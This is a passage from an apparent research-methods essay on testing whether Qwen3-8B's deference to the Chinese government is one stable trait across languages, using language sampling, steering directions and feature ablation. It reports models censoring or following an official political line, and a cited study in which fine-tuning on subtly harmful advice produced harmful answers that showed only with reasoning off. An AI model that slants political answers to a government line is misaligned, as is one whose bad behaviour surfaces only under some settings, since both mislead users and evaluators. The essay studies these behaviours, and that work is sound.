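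A small test would do better with what Ploeger and colleagues call variety sampling, which picks languages that are as different as possible in order to find exceptions. The common shortcut of choosing one language from each of several families is unreliable. In a database of 2,467 languages, the language with the most similar grammar to a given language belonged to another family 32% of the time.

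Grammar is probably the wrong kind of variety here anyway. Simplified and Traditional versions of the same Chinese sentence have the same grammar, yet Ko found large differences between models' answers about Taiwan in the two scripts. The sampling method accepts any measure of distance between languages, so an experimenter could use political and practical differences instead. One possible sample is:

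| Language | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Simplified and Traditional Chinese | The language itself from the political sources associated with each script |
| Japanese | Chinese characters from Chinese political writing |
| Vietnamese | Text from one-party communist states in general from text that reflects China's government |
| French | Distance from English from the effect of leaving English at all |
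| Swahili | Political content from a shortage of training text |

Swahili is worth including, but a match with English there would be weak evidence for a stable trait. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* suggests that a model with little training text in a language is less likely to behave differently there than in English. It may have learned no separate political behaviour from so little text. A match in a language with plenty of training text, such as Japanese, would be stronger evidence, because the model had more text from which to learn different behaviour.

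The experimenter should choose the languages before testing and report the results for all of them. It is reasonable to drop a language because its answers were incoherent, but the claim then no longer covers that language.

### Whether one trait needs one direction

A bilingual person can hold the same political view in both languages, and we would call it one view even if the brain represented it differently in each. By the same reasoning, Qwen3-8B could have a single political trait but represent it with different directions in English and Chinese. Requiring the same feature in both languages would then be too strict a test for a stable trait.

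The requirement is useful because the test is meant to show whether an intervention found in English will also work in other languages, and it won't if the languages have separate directions. A model that defers in both languages for separate internal reasons needs two interventions, even if its answers look like the product of one trait.

The objection is stronger when deciding whether two directions are separate. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that geometrically different directions, including ones altered at right angles to the original, could have indistinguishable effects on a model's behaviour. So a low similarity between an English direction and a Chinese one doesn't show that the model has two tendencies. Successful steering with one direction in both languages also doesn't show that this direction is the one that represents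 the tendency.

Testing whether the tendencies change together may be more informative. The experimenter could train Qwen3-8B on English text to answer questions about China plainly, then measure its answers in Chinese, as *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* did for opinions in Western languages. If deference also fell in Chinese, the two languages would share something that supports it, even if ablating the feature reduced deference only in English. That would be good evidence for one tendency in a broad sense, but it would not change the conclusion about the feature.

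### If the shared feature only marks a topic

Even if ablation works in every language, the feature may only detect sensitive Chinese topics. The model would then be using the same topic detector in every language, and calling the feature an allegiance would be wrong.

Frank presents Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, as a model that recognises these topics without censoring them. A classifier could detect political content in Yi's activations, but Yi refused none of the English prompts and about 6% of the Chinese ones. However, Frank left Yi out of the main results because of problems with the data and gives no narrative scores for it, so its answers may still have followed the official line. The case makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that a model can recognise political topics without deferring to the official line.

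Three additional tests could distinguish the two interpretations:

- **Official and critical accounts of the same event.** A topic marker should be about equally active on both. A feature for allegiance should respond differently to them.
- **Praise on a harmless subject.** The experimenter could ask how much credit the government deserves for China's high-speed railways. If ablation makes the answers less flattering, the feature does more than mark sensitive topics.
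- **Sensitive topics without a judgement.** The model could translate a sentence about Tiananmen or name the year of the protests. If ablation causes errors here, the feature probably carries information about the topic.

These tests should cover every language in the sample, because the feature might represent just the topic in English but something closer to approval in Chinese.

A feature that only marks a topic would still count as a stable trait under this test if the model's deference depended on it in every language. The verdict should then be that the model defers on topics the feature detects, not that the feature represents loyalty.

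### How much the word "trait" claims

In everyday use, a trait is something a person has that explains what they do. An intervention on a model supports a narrower claim. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about how models work internally and found that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed.

They also list evidence that would suggest the model itself uses a steering direction, including that the direction keeps working on different kinds of input. Testing several languages provides this kind of evidence, so a positive result would support a stronger conclusion than the English result alone. But it can't exclude every alternative. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Two mechanisms could also behave identically under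 every prompt in the test and differ under some other condition.

One such condition is whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest and harmful requests looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Qwen3-8B can also answer with or without reasoning, so its political deference could be the same in six languages and still depend on that setting.

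Che and Li provide an example of stronger evidence for a feature's role. They studied 147 features that a small model uses to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. Copying the features' values from a singular sentence into a matching plural one reproduced 95% of the normal difference between the two sentences in the model's preference for singular verbs. Copying in the other direction removed 95% of that difference.

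They then added a test called downstream rescue. They disturbed the model at an early stage, which weakened the preference, and restored the features' normal values at later stages while the disturbance continued. This reversed 88% of the damage, so most of the early disturbance's effect must have passed through those features. A similar test of the political feature in each language would give much better evidence that the feature mediates the model's deference. Grammar is far simpler than political deference, though, and tests of a single feature may never produce such high figures.

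Kaplan uses the word "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, without any claim about what causes them. In this test, "stable trait" adds a causal claim about the feature. A careful verdict includes the conditions along with the label, such as "With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B defers to the Chinese government on these questions in English, Chinese and Japanese, and ablating this feature at this layer weakens the deference in all three."
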